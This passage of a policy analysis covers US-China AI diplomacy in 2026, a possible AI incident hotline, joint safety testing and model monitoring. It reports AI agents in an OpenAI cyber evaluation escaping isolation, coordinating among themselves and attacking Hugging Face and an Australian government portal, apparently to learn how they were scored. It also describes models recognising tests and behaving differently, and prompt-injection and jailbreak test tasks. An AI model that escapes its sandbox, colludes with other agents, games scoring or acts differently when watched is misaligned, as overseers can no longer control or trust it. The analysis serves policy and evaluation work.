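They met again in Shenzhen on November 19. Trump told reporters that both favoured at least minimal safety measures but had not discussed what these would be, according to iDNES.cz's *Americký prezident Donald Trump se svým čínským protějškem Si Ťin-pchingem hovořil*. The next day Bessent announced the understanding on military AI in a television interview. His remarks, as The Straits Times quotes them, leave its scope unclear. He spoke first of human involvement in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and then of a ban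 on autonomy in major military actions. An air-defence system that fires automatically at an incoming missile would be covered by the first description but might not be by the second.

Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* notes that the Chinese foreign ministry's account of the meeting mentions human control of AI but no limits on military systems. It also asks whether a commander would have to confirm each strike or could approve a whole operation. By November 28 neither government had explained how the understanding would work or how anyone would monitor compliance, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. Beijing has not confirmed the understanding, so the main evidence for it is Bessent's statement.

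| Summit | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Beijing, May 2026 | Bessent: a "protocol" on best practices, to keep models from non-state actors | The presidents agreed to an intergovernmental dialogue on AI |
| Washington, September 2026 | "SI Dialogue", next exchange by November; channel for "SI incidents" | "AI Dialogue", next exchange in November; channel for AI incidents; AI must stay under human control |
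| Shenzhen, November 2026 | Bessent: no major military operation without a human involved | Prevent AI security risks and keep AI under human control |

Trump and Xi planned to meet for a fourth time at the G20 summit in Miami in December. On December 3, days before the planned meeting, The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026) reported that a memorandum on preventing military accidents was progressing slowly because American officials disagreed about it. China's September list had promised a memorandum on crisis communication "as soon as possible". Military officials from the two countries did meet twice in November, once on crisis communication and once on unsafe encounters at sea. But economic relations were getting worse. On November 30 the US government warned American companies of growing risks in China, and Beijing called the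 warning a smear, according to WPXI's *China pushes back after US warns of growing risks for American firms*.

Some news aggregators have reported that the US and China signed AI pacts in early and mid-2026. No official text or major news report supports these claims, and they conflict with the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September*, which describes the talks planned for September as the first on AI under the Trump administration.

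### How the channel would handle a runaway agent

Berkowitz notes that neither government has explained which incidents the channel is for or what a notice would contain. This could cause practical problems if, for example, an AI agent that an American company was testing got out of its test environment and entered the network of a Chinese electricity supplier.

The supplier would probably notice first. It would see an intruder working from rented servers, but it could not tell whether this was a runaway agent, a criminal or the American military. Chinese rules in force since November 2025 give operators of critical infrastructure at most an hour to report a serious cyber incident to the authorities. The American developer might not yet know anything was wrong, and it would have longer to report. A California law in effect since January 2026 gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety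 incident to the state, or 24 hours if it puts lives in imminent danger. Under Trump's executive order of June 2026, developers can volunteer their most capable models for government testing before release, but such tests would not show what an agent was doing at that moment. Beijing could therefore know about the intrusion days before Washington learned that an American company had caused it.

The governments would next have to decide whether the event was an AI incident. In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, the investor Stephen Wu asks whether the term would include a stolen model, an intrusion that used AI, or a market crash. Investigators often establish the cause of an intrusion last, so if the agreement required evidence that an AI system was responsible, Beijing could not use the channel in the hours when it most needed to. The governments could instead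 define incidents by their effects, such as an unexplained intrusion that threatens power, payments or hospitals. They could also require notice whenever a developer loses control of an agent that may have reached systems abroad. A definition this broad would produce false alarms, since hackers attack networks in both countries every day, but these would do less harm than misreading an attack.

No one in Washington is an obvious choice to send the message. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the part of the Commerce Department that tests frontier models, has the most relevant expertise, but it works with companies by voluntary agreement and cannot give them orders. The National Security Agency has technical skill and more political weight, but Beijing is unlikely to trust reassurance from an American intelligence service. Bessent has the president's confidence but only a small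 staff. Asia Society calls this an "expertise-authority gap" and finds a similar one in Beijing, where regulators, ministries, the security services and the army all have some responsibility for AI but none has a clear mandate to evaluate frontier models.

It is also unclear who would answer. Communication has so far depended largely on direct contact between senior officials, according to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026), which cites Reuters. This can be quick if the right official is awake, informed and willing to talk. In 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to set up a more dependable system, the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, which are permanently staffed offices that exchange official notices. Washington and Moscow gave the centres a role in cyber crises in 2013, according to War on the Rocks. A similar arrangement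 for AI would need duty officers in both capitals, each with a list of people to call at every major developer.

A useful first message from Washington would give the time of the escape, the servers involved, whether the agent was still running and how the electricity supplier could block it. It should go out within hours, even if incomplete, because Beijing would be deciding how to respond in the meantime. Washington would also want to say that no American agency had ordered the intrusion, but Beijing could not take this on trust, since a government that had ordered an attack would say the same.

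Details that Chinese engineers could check would be more persuasive. If Washington announced that the company would shut the agent down at a particular minute, and the intruder disappeared on time, Beijing would know that the people it was talking to controlled the agent. It still would not know whether the intrusion had been an accident. Washington would also have to decide whether to reveal the software flaw the agent had used. The supplier would need to know about it to protect itself, but American networks might have the same flaw.

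The reverse case would be harder if the agent ran on a Chinese open-weight model. A person in a third country could download the model, remove its safeguards and use it to attack an American network from servers in the United States. Beijing might not know about the attack or be able to stop it. Bessent already complains about "dangerous" Chinese models that attackers use, so Washington could easily think Beijing was hiding what it knew. An agreement would need to specify whether the country of the developer, the operator or the servers must give notice.

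AI could also cause a crisis without entering anyone's network. According to War on the Rocks, Washington and Beijing came close to fighting in the spring of 2026, during the American military operation against Iran, because of a false intelligence report that AI had generated. A channel could help in such a case only if the misled government used it to ask a question before acting.

### What anyone knew after the Hugging Face breach

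The breach of Hugging Face in July 2026 shows how slowly the facts of an AI incident can emerge. OpenAI and Hugging Face are based in the United States, so Washington would have had no reason to notify Beijing. But the same agents could have attacked a Chinese company. The dates below come from OpenAI's technical report on the incident and an investigation by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, both published in August 2026.

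| Date | What happened | What Washington could have told Beijing if the target had been Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| July 11–13 | OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a cyber evaluation | Nothing, unless OpenAI had noticed and reported it |
| July 16 | Hugging Face disclosed the attack | That no American agency had ordered it, after checking with each of them |
| July 20 | OpenAI found that its agents were probably responsible and moved to contain them | The likely source and the steps to stop it |
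| August 26 | METR reported on the agents' behaviour | The scale of the attack and its probable motive |

For a week after the attack ended, no one could honestly have named its source in a notice. The victim would have had good reason to suspect a government. METR found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had supposedly isolated from one another, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. From outside, this could have looked like a large, well-organised operation. According to METR, the agents seem to have been trying mainly to learn how the evaluation's scoring system worked. No one could have given Beijing this explanation in the first days, and it would have sounded like a poor excuse.

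The delay in July arose inside OpenAI, so a hotline between governments would not have shortened it. Anthropic took longer in some cases. It disclosed its own models' breaches at the end of July, but they had happened in evaluations going back to April, according to Anadolu Agency. How useful a channel is therefore depends on how closely developers watch their own agents and how soon they must report what they find.

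Even so, a channel would have been of some use before July 20. Beijing could have passed on technical evidence of the attack, which might have helped Washington find the responsible company sooner, and Washington could have asked for time. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted in The Straits Times, considers a hotline a step in the right direction because it is now unclear how either government would assure the other that no deliberate attack was under way. OpenAI has acknowledged that its agents also hacked into a data portal of the Australian government, which, as an American ally, had little reason to suspect an attack by Washington.

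### The unanswered call and the promise on cyber theft

A hotline is useless if one side refuses to answer. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed its territory, Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin tried to reach his Chinese counterpart on the Defense Telephone Link, a crisis line. The Chinese military did not connect the call. The Chinese defence ministry said at the time that Washington had not created the right atmosphere for a conversation. The refusal was evidently deliberate, so better equipment would not have prevented it. Kimmel, a former American diplomat who wrote about the planned AI dialogue in the newsletter ChinaTalk, fears that an AI hotline could fail in the same way.

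China has also suspended whole dialogues to show displeasure. After US House Speaker Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan in 2022, China broke off climate talks and several military and law enforcement dialogues. Kimmel mentions similar breaks after NATO bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999 and after an American surveillance plane collided with a Chinese jet in 2001. In each case, Beijing cut contact when the risk of a misunderstanding was higher than usual. Many people in Washington would expect China to do the same if an American AI agent damaged something important there.

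Kimmel's other precedent is a promise the US and China made during Xi's state visit in 2015 not to conduct or knowingly support cyber theft of trade secrets to benefit their companies. Kimmel calls the agreement short-lived and unenforceable, but the evidence is a little more mixed. The security company FireEye observed fewer Chinese intrusions into foreign companies by 2016, though the decline had begun about a year before the promise. In 2018, a senior National Security Agency official said China had gone well beyond what the agreement allowed.

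The promise covered only theft intended to give companies an advantage, and Kimmel points out that neither government trusted the other to judge intent. A channel for AI accidents has the same weakness, because deciding whether an intrusion was an accident also requires judging intent. A government could attack deliberately and then use the channel to report a malfunction. The danger would be smaller if the agreement required both governments to stop and repair the damage whatever the cause, because claiming an accident would then bring no advantage.

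### The dispute over the dialogue's aim

American analysts disagree about what the dialogue should try to achieve. MacCarthy and Schonander want specialists from both governments to share practices for handling a short list of risks: cyberattacks, help with biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, and errors that could cripple critical infrastructure. They would leave chip exports, China's preference for open-weight models, and Chinese access to American models off the agenda.

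Paul Triolo wants a crisis-management mechanism in which the governments would agree on red lines for AI-enabled cyber operations, biosecurity, military escalation by autonomous systems, theft of models, and use by third parties. He expected less from the first meeting, telling Reuters in July that the two sides might agree on basic terms, such as what counts as a frontier model. Even this could be difficult. Kimmel warns that when Chinese officials call for "secure and controllable" AI, they may mean protecting Chinese technology from foreign threats, whereas Americans may think of protecting users.

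Chris McGuire, whose proposal for modest constraints on both countries goes furthest, also favours tighter export controls to keep the American lead as large as possible. Beijing has little reason to accept that combination, since it would keep China behind. Kimmel observes that in nuclear weapons, China appears to be building towards parity first and is unwilling to negotiate limits while it is behind.

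Much of the dispute is about whether a measure is useful when only one side adopts it. Better safety tests protect the country that runs them whatever its rival does, so MacCarthy and Schonander's parallel approach suits them well. A hotline works only if both sides take part. MacCarthy and Schonander do allow for a commitment to make contact outside scheduled meetings when something urgent happens, but a channel that works in a crisis also requires, among other things, an agreed definition of an incident and a duty to answer. The September agreement combined an exchange of views with the beginnings of the crisis mechanism that Triolo proposed, but it contains none of the constraints McGuire wants.

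The War on the Rocks article gives reasons not to expect such constraints soon. Cheating on limits would be hard to detect, and governments don't want to give up a technology whose military value they cannot yet judge. The general climate is also poor, since New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear arsenals, expired in February 2026. Confidence-building measures are more promising, according to the article, because they require only a shared wish to avoid an accidental war. But they can develop slowly, and 24 years passed between the first hotline and the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers. Governments can also use such lines to deliver warnings. In October 2016 President Barack Obama used the link with Moscow to warn President Vladimir Putin about interference in the American election.

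McGuire agrees with MacCarthy and Schonander that the talks should not cover export controls. Keeping them out may be hard, because Bessent and He also negotiate on trade. Fudan University's analysis predicted for this reason that the AI talks would lean towards trade-related issues. The weeks around the Shenzhen summit offer some evidence that AI talks can continue alongside disputes over export controls. On November 15 the State Department announced a declaration with nine partner countries on protecting AI supply chains, and a day later the Commerce Department tightened limits on China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. Beijing called the limits on rented chips "economic coercion", but Xi still discussed AI with Trump, although this was a mild test compared with the Taiwan visit or the balloon.

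To find out which subjects could survive such tensions, Kimmel asked two groups of experts to rate twelve possible topics from 1 to 5, both for the chance of meaningful progress in official talks and for their importance in reducing serious risks from AI. One group had taken part in official dialogues with China under Obama, Trump and Biden. The other was involved in Track 2 talks on AI safety.

Both groups thought cooperation would be valuable, but they disagreed about its chances of success. The former officials thought productive dialogue was more likely than not on only two topics: nuclear risk, on which Biden and Xi had already reached an understanding, and the use of new models to find and repair flaws in open-source software. The Track 2 participants were more optimistic about nearly every topic. Experience may bias both groups, since the former officials have watched many talks with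 China fail and the Track 2 participants spend their time on talks that depend on participants' hope of progress. The officials' view deserves more weight on feasibility, because they have seen promising ideas go through government approval.

When Kimmel combined the two ratings, the leading topics were AI-enabled chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive threats; biosecurity controls on models; non-state actors; and nuclear risk. Most of these concern what a third party could do with a model, and neither government can judge that danger without testing the model.

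## Shared safety tests

Governments have practised joint testing more than any other part of a narrow agreement, but China has not taken part. Most of the work happens in a group now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), a post by the UK's AI Security Institute, lists ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. The group was called the International Network of AI Safety Institutes until a meeting in San Diego. *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*, from the British Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, announced the change and the UK's new role as coordinator. The new name is more accurate because the members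 mostly compare ways of measuring models and do not approve or reject products.

### The steps of a joint test

Testers begin by choosing a risk. The network's members chose fraud, leaks of sensitive information and cyberattack for their third and largest exercise, which *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes in detail. Fraud was an uncontroversial choice because criminals already use AI to write phishing emails. The US and Chinese governments would find it harder to agree on a risk such as biological weapons, because even their choice of questions could reveal what they know.

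Testers next write tasks that a model can pass or fail. For fraud and leaks, the network used 156 tasks in each language, most of them adapted from public collections. Many were originally questions for a chatbot, so the testers changed requests for advice into orders to act. They also wrote 132 simulated tools, such as a search function, which an AI agent could use without affecting anyone. Some tasks asked for something plainly harmful, such as a fake passport. Others were harmless, but a file the agent had to read contained a hidden instruction to send the user's money to a stranger. Small mistakes in a task can distort the result. One cyber task told the agent to open "encrypt.txt" when the file was really "encrypt.py", and this error alone caused four of ten attempts to fail.

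Testers must then decide how much effort to put into drawing out the model's best performance, a process they call elicitation. In the network's pilot exercise in late 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes all gave Meta's Llama 3.1 405B the same reading test, SQuAD 2.0. The Americans told the model to reason step by step and spent time improving their instructions. It scored 82.7 in their test, compared with 77.5 in Singapore's and 73.3 in Britain's, which both used basic instructions, according to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models*. All three scores are valid, but the American one is a better guide to what a determined attacker could get out of the model, and the other two to what a casual user would get.

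To check for dangerous abilities, testers may also want a version of the model without its safeguards. In May 2026, CAISI, the American testing body, signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that allow for this (Digital Policy Alert, *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing*, 2026). A company might accept such a request from its own government but refuse it from a foreign one.

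Equipment can fail during a test in ways that look like failures of the model. In the third exercise's cyber tests, a keyword search found signs of a fault in the simulated computer in 40 per cent of one model's failed attempts and 13 per cent of the other's. A tester who counts all of these attempts against the model will underestimate what it can do.

Scoring is simple when a task has one right answer, but an agent's behaviour has to be judged, and the network used both people and other language models to do this. Depending on the language, one judge model disagreed with the human reviewers in 15 to 36 per cent of cases and the other in 23 to 41 per cent. The judge models were usually more lenient. For example, when a task told an agent to move money from stolen accounts into a personal one, they classified the request as harmless. The reviewers sometimes disagreed with each other too.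 They had to decide, for instance, whether an agent leaks a patient's details if it sends them to a doctor without removing the name.

When the institutes compare their results, they may find differences that have nothing to do with the model. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, Singapore's first score in the pilot was 89.9 per cent and the American score was 96.4. The teams shared their code and logs and traced the gap to how the software extracted answers and to limits on the length of the model's reasoning. They could not have found the cause without reading each other's logs. Singapore's corrected score was 96.2.

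Finally, the testers have to agree on what to publish. The pilot's participants recommended registering the plan in advance and settling how to report negative results. Anonymity can make agreement easier. In the second exercise, the network named the two models it tested but did not say which results belonged to which, and in the third it did not name any models. This protects developers, but a government or customer cannot act on the findings.

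Even friendly institutes can publish a report that contradicts itself. Seah and colleagues examined the effect of temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's output is. In their statistical analysis, higher temperatures hurt Model E and left Model F unaffected, but they state the reverse in their closing recommendations. Rival governments would therefore be wise to exchange the underlying data as well as agree on a joint text.

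### The network's exercises

| | Pilot, late 2024 | Second exercise, presented February 2025 | Third exercise, published January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models | Llama 3.1 405B | Mistral Large and Gemma 2 (27B) | Unnamed; two tested as agents for fraud and leaks, two for cyberattack |
| Tasks | Mathematics, reading, general knowledge | Privacy, violent and non-violent crime, intellectual property, jailbreaks; cyberattack | Fraud, leaks of sensitive information, cyberattack |
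| Languages | English, plus one test in 14 languages | Ten | Nine for fraud and leaks |
| Main finding | Small differences in method changed scores by 5 to 10 points | Safeguards were slightly weaker outside English | Agents behaved safely in fewer than half of the fraud and leak tasks |

The second exercise covered Cantonese, English, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Malay, Mandarin Chinese and Telugu. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) found that safety results in every language stayed within about 10 to 15 per cent of the English ones. Protection was weakest against jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get round a model's safeguards. In several languages, including Mandarin, the models sometimes gave a warning followed by part of the harmful instructions. Human reviewers also caught errors in the automated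 scores, especially in Telugu and Farsi (International Network of AI Safety Institutes, *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages*, 2025).

The most useful of these findings for a US-China test is that the same model can get different results in Mandarin and English. An American institute that tests a Chinese model only in English could miss a weakness that Chinese users would find quickly, and a Chinese institute that tests an American model only in Mandarin could have the same problem.

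The third exercise dropped Cantonese and Malay, added Hindi, and tested agents instead of chatbots. Model A passed between 33 and 57 per cent of the fraud and leak tasks, depending on the language, and Model B between 14 and 35 per cent. The best results in the second exercise were about 99 per cent. The models and tasks were different, so the comparison is rough, but Seah and colleagues think the lower pass rates may show agents are harder to make safe.

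An agent could get a low pass rate without doing harm, because on harmless tasks the testers also recorded a failure if it refused to help or could not work out how to use its tools. A high pass rate could also reflect incompetence. The Canadian testers found that hidden malicious instructions worked less often in Farsi than in English, and concluded that this was because the models were worse at following them in Farsi. The testers expect the models to become less safe in Farsi as their command of the language improves. If an agreement set a pass mark on a score like this, an incompetent model could meet it.

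In the cyber tests, the choice of benchmark affected the results more than anything else the testers varied. Both models did much worse on Cybench, a set of 40 professional-level hacking challenges, than on Intercode, a set of 79 easier ones. Taking away one of an agent's tools or changing its instructions made no significant difference. That may be because neither model was very capable, and a stronger one might have made better use of the tools and instructions.

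The American institute helped lead the pilot, but Seah and colleagues do not list it among the nine participants in the third exercise. The testers still used its version of Cybench. The network completed its first written guidance on good practice in mid-2026, more than a year and a half after its launch. If institutes that work together regularly needed that long, American and Chinese testers would probably need longer to agree on a full method, so they might do better to start with one narrow test.

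### When two institutes get different scores

Suppose an American and a Chinese institute test the same model for its ability to break into computers. Each draws its own sample of 200 tasks from a common pool and runs each task once. The American institute reports a success rate of 62 per cent and the Chinese one 55 per cent. If the agreement calls for an alert at 60 per cent, only the American result would trigger one.

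The standard error of the gap, which measures how much it would vary from sample to sample by chance, is

√(0.62 × 0.38 / 200 + 0.55 × 0.45 / 200) ≈ 0.049, or 4.9 percentage points.

A 95 per cent interval extends 1.96 standard errors on each side of the observed gap, which gives 7 ± 9.6 points, or about −3 to 17. The interval includes zero, so the whole gap may be due to chance. But it also extends to about 17 points, so the result does not show that the two methods agree. This evidence would not justify either side in accusing the other of manipulating the test.

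One solution is to use more tasks. If each institute used about 380 tasks, a gap of seven points would be just large enough for the confidence interval to exclude zero. Each institute would need about 770 tasks to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a true gap of that size.

The institutes could solve this with less work by both running the same 200 tasks, so that neither gets an easier set. They might get the same result on 180 tasks, while the model succeeds on 17 of the others only in the American run and on 3 only in the Chinese run. The gap would still be seven points, but the interval would shrink to about 3 to 11, making chance an unlikely explanation. The institutes could then examine the 20 tasks with different results one by one.

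The institutes should also run each task several times, because agents are inconsistent. In the third exercise, each model tested on cyber tasks solved about half of the Intercode tasks in some of its ten attempts but not in others. Seah and colleagues found that uncertainty fell over the first five attempts and then levelled off. The institutes would have to decide whether to report the average success rate or the share of tasks that the model solved at least once. The second measure is relevant to attackers who can try repeatedly without being noticed, because they need only one success.

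Statistics can rule out chance as the explanation for a gap between test results, but cannot identify its cause. Singapore's and the United States' results on GSM8K differed by 6.5 points. With more than 1,300 test questions, that difference was much too large to be chance, but it came entirely from the software.

### What each arrangement reveals

Two governments could share tests in at least four ways, which differ mainly in how much each side must take on trust.

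| Arrangement | What each government learns | What it still does not know |
|---|---|---|
| Each tests its own models with a common method | How the other side tests, and the scores it chooses to report | Whether those scores are true |
| The two sides swap test sets | Which abilities the other side worries about and how it measures them | How the other side's models perform, unless it reports this |
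| Both test the same open-weight model | Whether the two methods give the same answer | Anything about unreleased or closed models |
| Each tests the other's closed models | What the other side's strongest available models can do | Whether the developer has supplied the model it really uses |

A common method is closest to the exchange of testing practices that Bessent said he expected in November 2026, according to The Straits Times. It requires no access to anyone's models, but a government could hide a dangerous result by leaving it out. Sheehan (2026), in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, argues that such exchanges are informative anyway. American officials cannot simply trust that China is testing for a given risk, but in a technical conversation they can usually tell whether their counterparts have thought about it seriously. This is plausible, though officials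 would learn more about their counterparts' competence than about their intentions.

Swapping test sets goes further, because each side can privately run the other's tasks on its own models and might discover a danger that its own tests had missed. In *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority*, MacCarthy and Schonander propose a version of this in which the two sides exchange methods for probing models on biological and chemical weapons. They point out that Washington and Moscow worked together on techniques for inspection and satellite monitoring during the Cold War. Unlike a satellite technique, however, a test set can become useless once shared, because a developer can train a model on the answers and make its score meaningless.

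Both governments can test the same open-weight model without needing each other's permission or having to believe each other's account. Each can download the parameters, run the same tasks and publish its logs. All the models in the network's first two exercises had published weights. These tests reveal nothing about private models, but the two governments could use the results to judge whether a future disagreement about a private model was likely to come from the model or from the test, so this is probably the best place for Washington and Beijing to start. They could choose one Chinese and one American model to avoid singling out either country.

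Only tests of closed models would give a government independent evidence about the other side's strongest systems. The United States and the United Kingdom have come closest to such testing. In April 2024 they agreed to test advanced models jointly and share access to them, according to UK AISI. Later that year their institutes tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and then OpenAI's o1, each before its public release. The tests covered biology, cyberattacks and software development, and each institute ran its own. o1 solved 45 per cent of one American set of 40 cyber challenges, while the best older model solved 35 per cent.

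These tests depended on the companies' consent and on a close alliance. Microsoft's *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation* describes more recent agreements with both institutes and stresses that they have national security expertise the company lacks. Few American companies would say the same of a Chinese institute. Even with permission, a foreign tester who accesses a model over the internet cannot be sure it is the version the company's own staff use.

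### Unequal access

Americans can already test most Chinese models, because Chinese developers publish the parameters. In April 2026 CAISI (2026) ran DeepSeek V4 Pro on rented cloud chips with DeepSeek's recommended settings. It first reproduced one of DeepSeek's published results to check its set-up.

CAISI then estimated the model's overall ability with a method from educational testing. The method gives each model i an ability θᵢ and each task j a difficulty δⱼ, and assumes that the model solves the task with probability

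pᵢⱼ = σ(θᵢ − δⱼ),

where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty succeeds half the time. CAISI fitted this formula to results from 35 models on 16 benchmarks and converted abilities to a scale on which every 200 points triple the odds of success. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so the American model's odds of solving a given task were about 12 times as high.

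According to CAISI, the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the leading American models. DeepSeek's own figures suggested a gap of about two months. The difference came largely from the choice of tests. On GPQA-Diamond, a public set of science questions, V4 Pro scored 90 per cent and GPT-5.5 scored 96. On PortBench, a programming test that CAISI keeps private, they scored 44 and 78 per cent. DeepSeek may have reported the benchmarks on which its model did best, or the model may have been trained on some of the public questions. CAISI had committed to its benchmarks in advance, so it is less likely to have picked tests to produce a large gap. But DeepSeek cannot check the PortBench result, because it does not have the tasks.

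Beijing also has reason to doubt that these exercises are neutral. CAISI's 2025 evaluation found that earlier DeepSeek models lagged behind American ones in performance, cost, security and adoption, and it warned of risks to US national security (NIST, *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*). Another evaluation by CAISI (2025), published that December, measured how often models repeated the Chinese Communist Party's talking points, which China would be very unlikely to accept as a subject for a joint test. However, CAISI also publishes results favourable to a Chinese company. It found V4 Pro cheaper to run than a comparable American model on five of seven benchmarks.

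Some tests of Chinese models concern shared dangers. MacCarthy and Schonander cite an evaluation in which the Chinese model Kimi K2.5 refused requests for help with biological weapons less reliably than American models. British tests of Chinese models are harder to trace. For example, UK AISI helped run the cyber tests in the third network exercise, but the two open models are identified only as E and F, so readers cannot tell where they came from.

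Chinese testers have no similar access to the strongest American models. They needed Anthropic's consent to examine Mythos, and the company refused. In June 2026 the US government showed that it could also block access. On June 12 the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence before any foreign person could use its Mythos and Fable models, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). SiliconANGLE's *White House forces Anthropic to disable new frontier models* (2026) reported that the order applied to citizens of allied countries and to Anthropic's own foreign employees. Under its terms, British staff at UK AISI would also have needed a licence.

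Anthropic could not easily sort its users by nationality, so it shut off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all customers, as Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reported the next day. The shutdown disrupted even the US National Security Agency, which had been using Mythos. In late June the government let about 100 organisations resume using Mythos 5, according to Nextgov's *US to lift export controls on key Anthropic models* (2026).

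Accounts of what happened next conflict. On June 30 Anthropic said that the government had lifted the controls on both models, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that exporting either no longer required a licence (Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* quotes him). Two weeks later, MacCarthy and Schonander wrote that the government still restricted Mythos 5 to approved American users. The accounts may differ partly because Anthropic had only ever offered Mythos 5 to vetted organisations. On either account, a Chinese institute could at most hope to test Fable 5, whose safeguards block sensitive questions about biology and hacking. Such a test would show how well the safeguards work but not what the model could do without them.

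Washington also asked OpenAI to restrict its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners at first, according to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026). An institute that had planned a joint test for June would have lost access halfway through. Any agreement that includes closed models would therefore need a standing licence for the testers.

The asymmetry weakens Beijing's bargaining position, because Washington would gain little from a promise of access to models it can download. But American testers cannot see a Chinese model before its release, when a warning could still prevent publication. In principle, China could offer early access in return for supervised tests of American models. However, MacCarthy and Schonander quote Triolo describing such access as "politically radioactive" in the United States.

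### How shared tests go wrong

A model's score can depend heavily on the test software, or harness, which presents the tasks and passes the model's actions back. CAISI says its scores on SWE-Bench Verified, a set of programming tasks, tend to be lower than other testers'. It thinks this is probably because of differences in the instructions, the harness and the limit on how much text the model may process. The effect could be larger if a developer built a harness around its own model. For example, a model might score 60 per cent on a set of hacking tasks with a standard harness and 90 per cent with its developer's.

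If Washington reported one of these figures and Beijing the other, each might suspect the other of bad faith. Testers can avoid this by agreeing on a harness in advance. The network did so for the cyber part of its second exercise, using a British program called Inspect, and found that it saved time in reviewing the results. But a common harness can also lead all the testers to make the same error. If both governments used the standard harness in this example, they would agree on 60 per cent and miss what the model could do with better support. The higher score is the one that matters for a dangerous ability, so testers should also report a score from the strongest set-up they can build. However, only the developer may know how to build it, and a foreign developer has little reason to help.

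Another difficulty is that some models detect when they are being tested. In the third exercise, an agent told to create a false identity and apply for a US social security number did so, but described the work as a simulation and advised using such methods responsibly. In English alone, the testers counted at least two such cases for Model A and five for Model B. Here the models behaved worse because they treated the task as having no real consequences. A model that behaves well only when it detects a test would be a greater problem for an agreement, because the same false result would reassure its developer and both governments.

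The usual remedy is to make tests more realistic. Some of the network's simulated tools were recognizably fake. For example, a copy of the search function on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, did not accept commands that work on the real site. Better copies would help, but testers cannot give an agent real bank accounts or real victims, and Seah and colleagues saw some signs of recognition that were unrelated to the tools. Testers can also read the model's written reasoning for hints that it suspects a test. This works only if the model writes its suspicions down, and the owner of a closed model may not let foreigners see the reasoning. Continuing observation inside the laboratories could provide evidence from ordinary use, but it would require far more access than a single test.

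Tests also go out of date quickly. The network acknowledged that two of its three pilot benchmarks were probably saturated, meaning that good models already scored too close to the maximum to be distinguished. Developers may also train on public tasks, by accident or on purpose. Governments can respond by writing new tasks and keeping them private, as CAISI did with PortBench, but then the other side cannot check the result. A possible compromise is to keep a large private pool of tasks and release a random part of it after each round, so that the other side could inspect it. The testers would then replace the released tasks. This would be expensive, since experts have to write and check every new task, and a small institute might not be able to keep up.

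Some test tasks are too dangerous to share. A good test of whether a model could help someone make a pathogen has to focus on the steps people find hardest, so the questions and correct answers would help a weapon-maker. Sheehan warns that working out how to test for an ability can come close to working out how to build it. The Canadian institute recommends "selective disclosure", in which testers explain their purpose and method but withhold sensitive data on weapons, cyberattacks and jailbreaks.

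Sheehan suggests that if a technical exchange looks too risky, officials could discuss their general approach to testing instead. This is safer, but it would miss some technical problems. In the pilot, a limit on the length of answers and a fault in reading them changed a score by six points, and a general discussion would not have uncovered either. Another option is to run one side's secret tasks on the other side's model inside a sealed computing environment that releases only the score. CAISI has signed a research agreement with OpenMined, a non-profit that develops software for analysing data without revealing it. Such a system could protect both the questions and the model. But if the score was lower than expected, neither side could open the logs to find out whether the model was harmless or the test had broken down.

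## Joint monitoring of models and training runs

Monitoring, unlike a single safety test, continues while a company installs chips, trains a model, uses it internally and offers it to the public. The United States and China have announced no joint monitoring. So far there are technical proposals, some national rules, and an experiment in which two American companies have let outside researchers into their laboratories.

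A government could watch four things in another country, and the table shows how each might work.

| What to watch | Data that goes in | Who examines it | What the other government receives | What could be missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips and data centres | Sales records, serial numbers, counts on site, location signals | A national regulator or visiting inspectors | The number of chips and their general location | Chips missing from the records; what the chips are computing |
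| Training runs | Advance notices, logs of chip use, power readings | Auditors, who repeat part of the work | Notice of large runs, and assurance that there are no others | Runs divided among sites; progress that needs little extra compute |
| Unreleased models | Internal test results, transcripts, staff interviews | Evaluators working inside the company | Their conclusions, with some evidence removed | Whatever the company withholds; companies that admit no one |
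| Models in public use | Official filings, incident reports, proof of which model gave an answer | Regulators and independent researchers | A list of approved models and known problems | Models for internal use; modified copies of open-weight models |

Chip counts tell a government what its rival is able to train, but only access to the models shows what they can do.

### Chips and data centres

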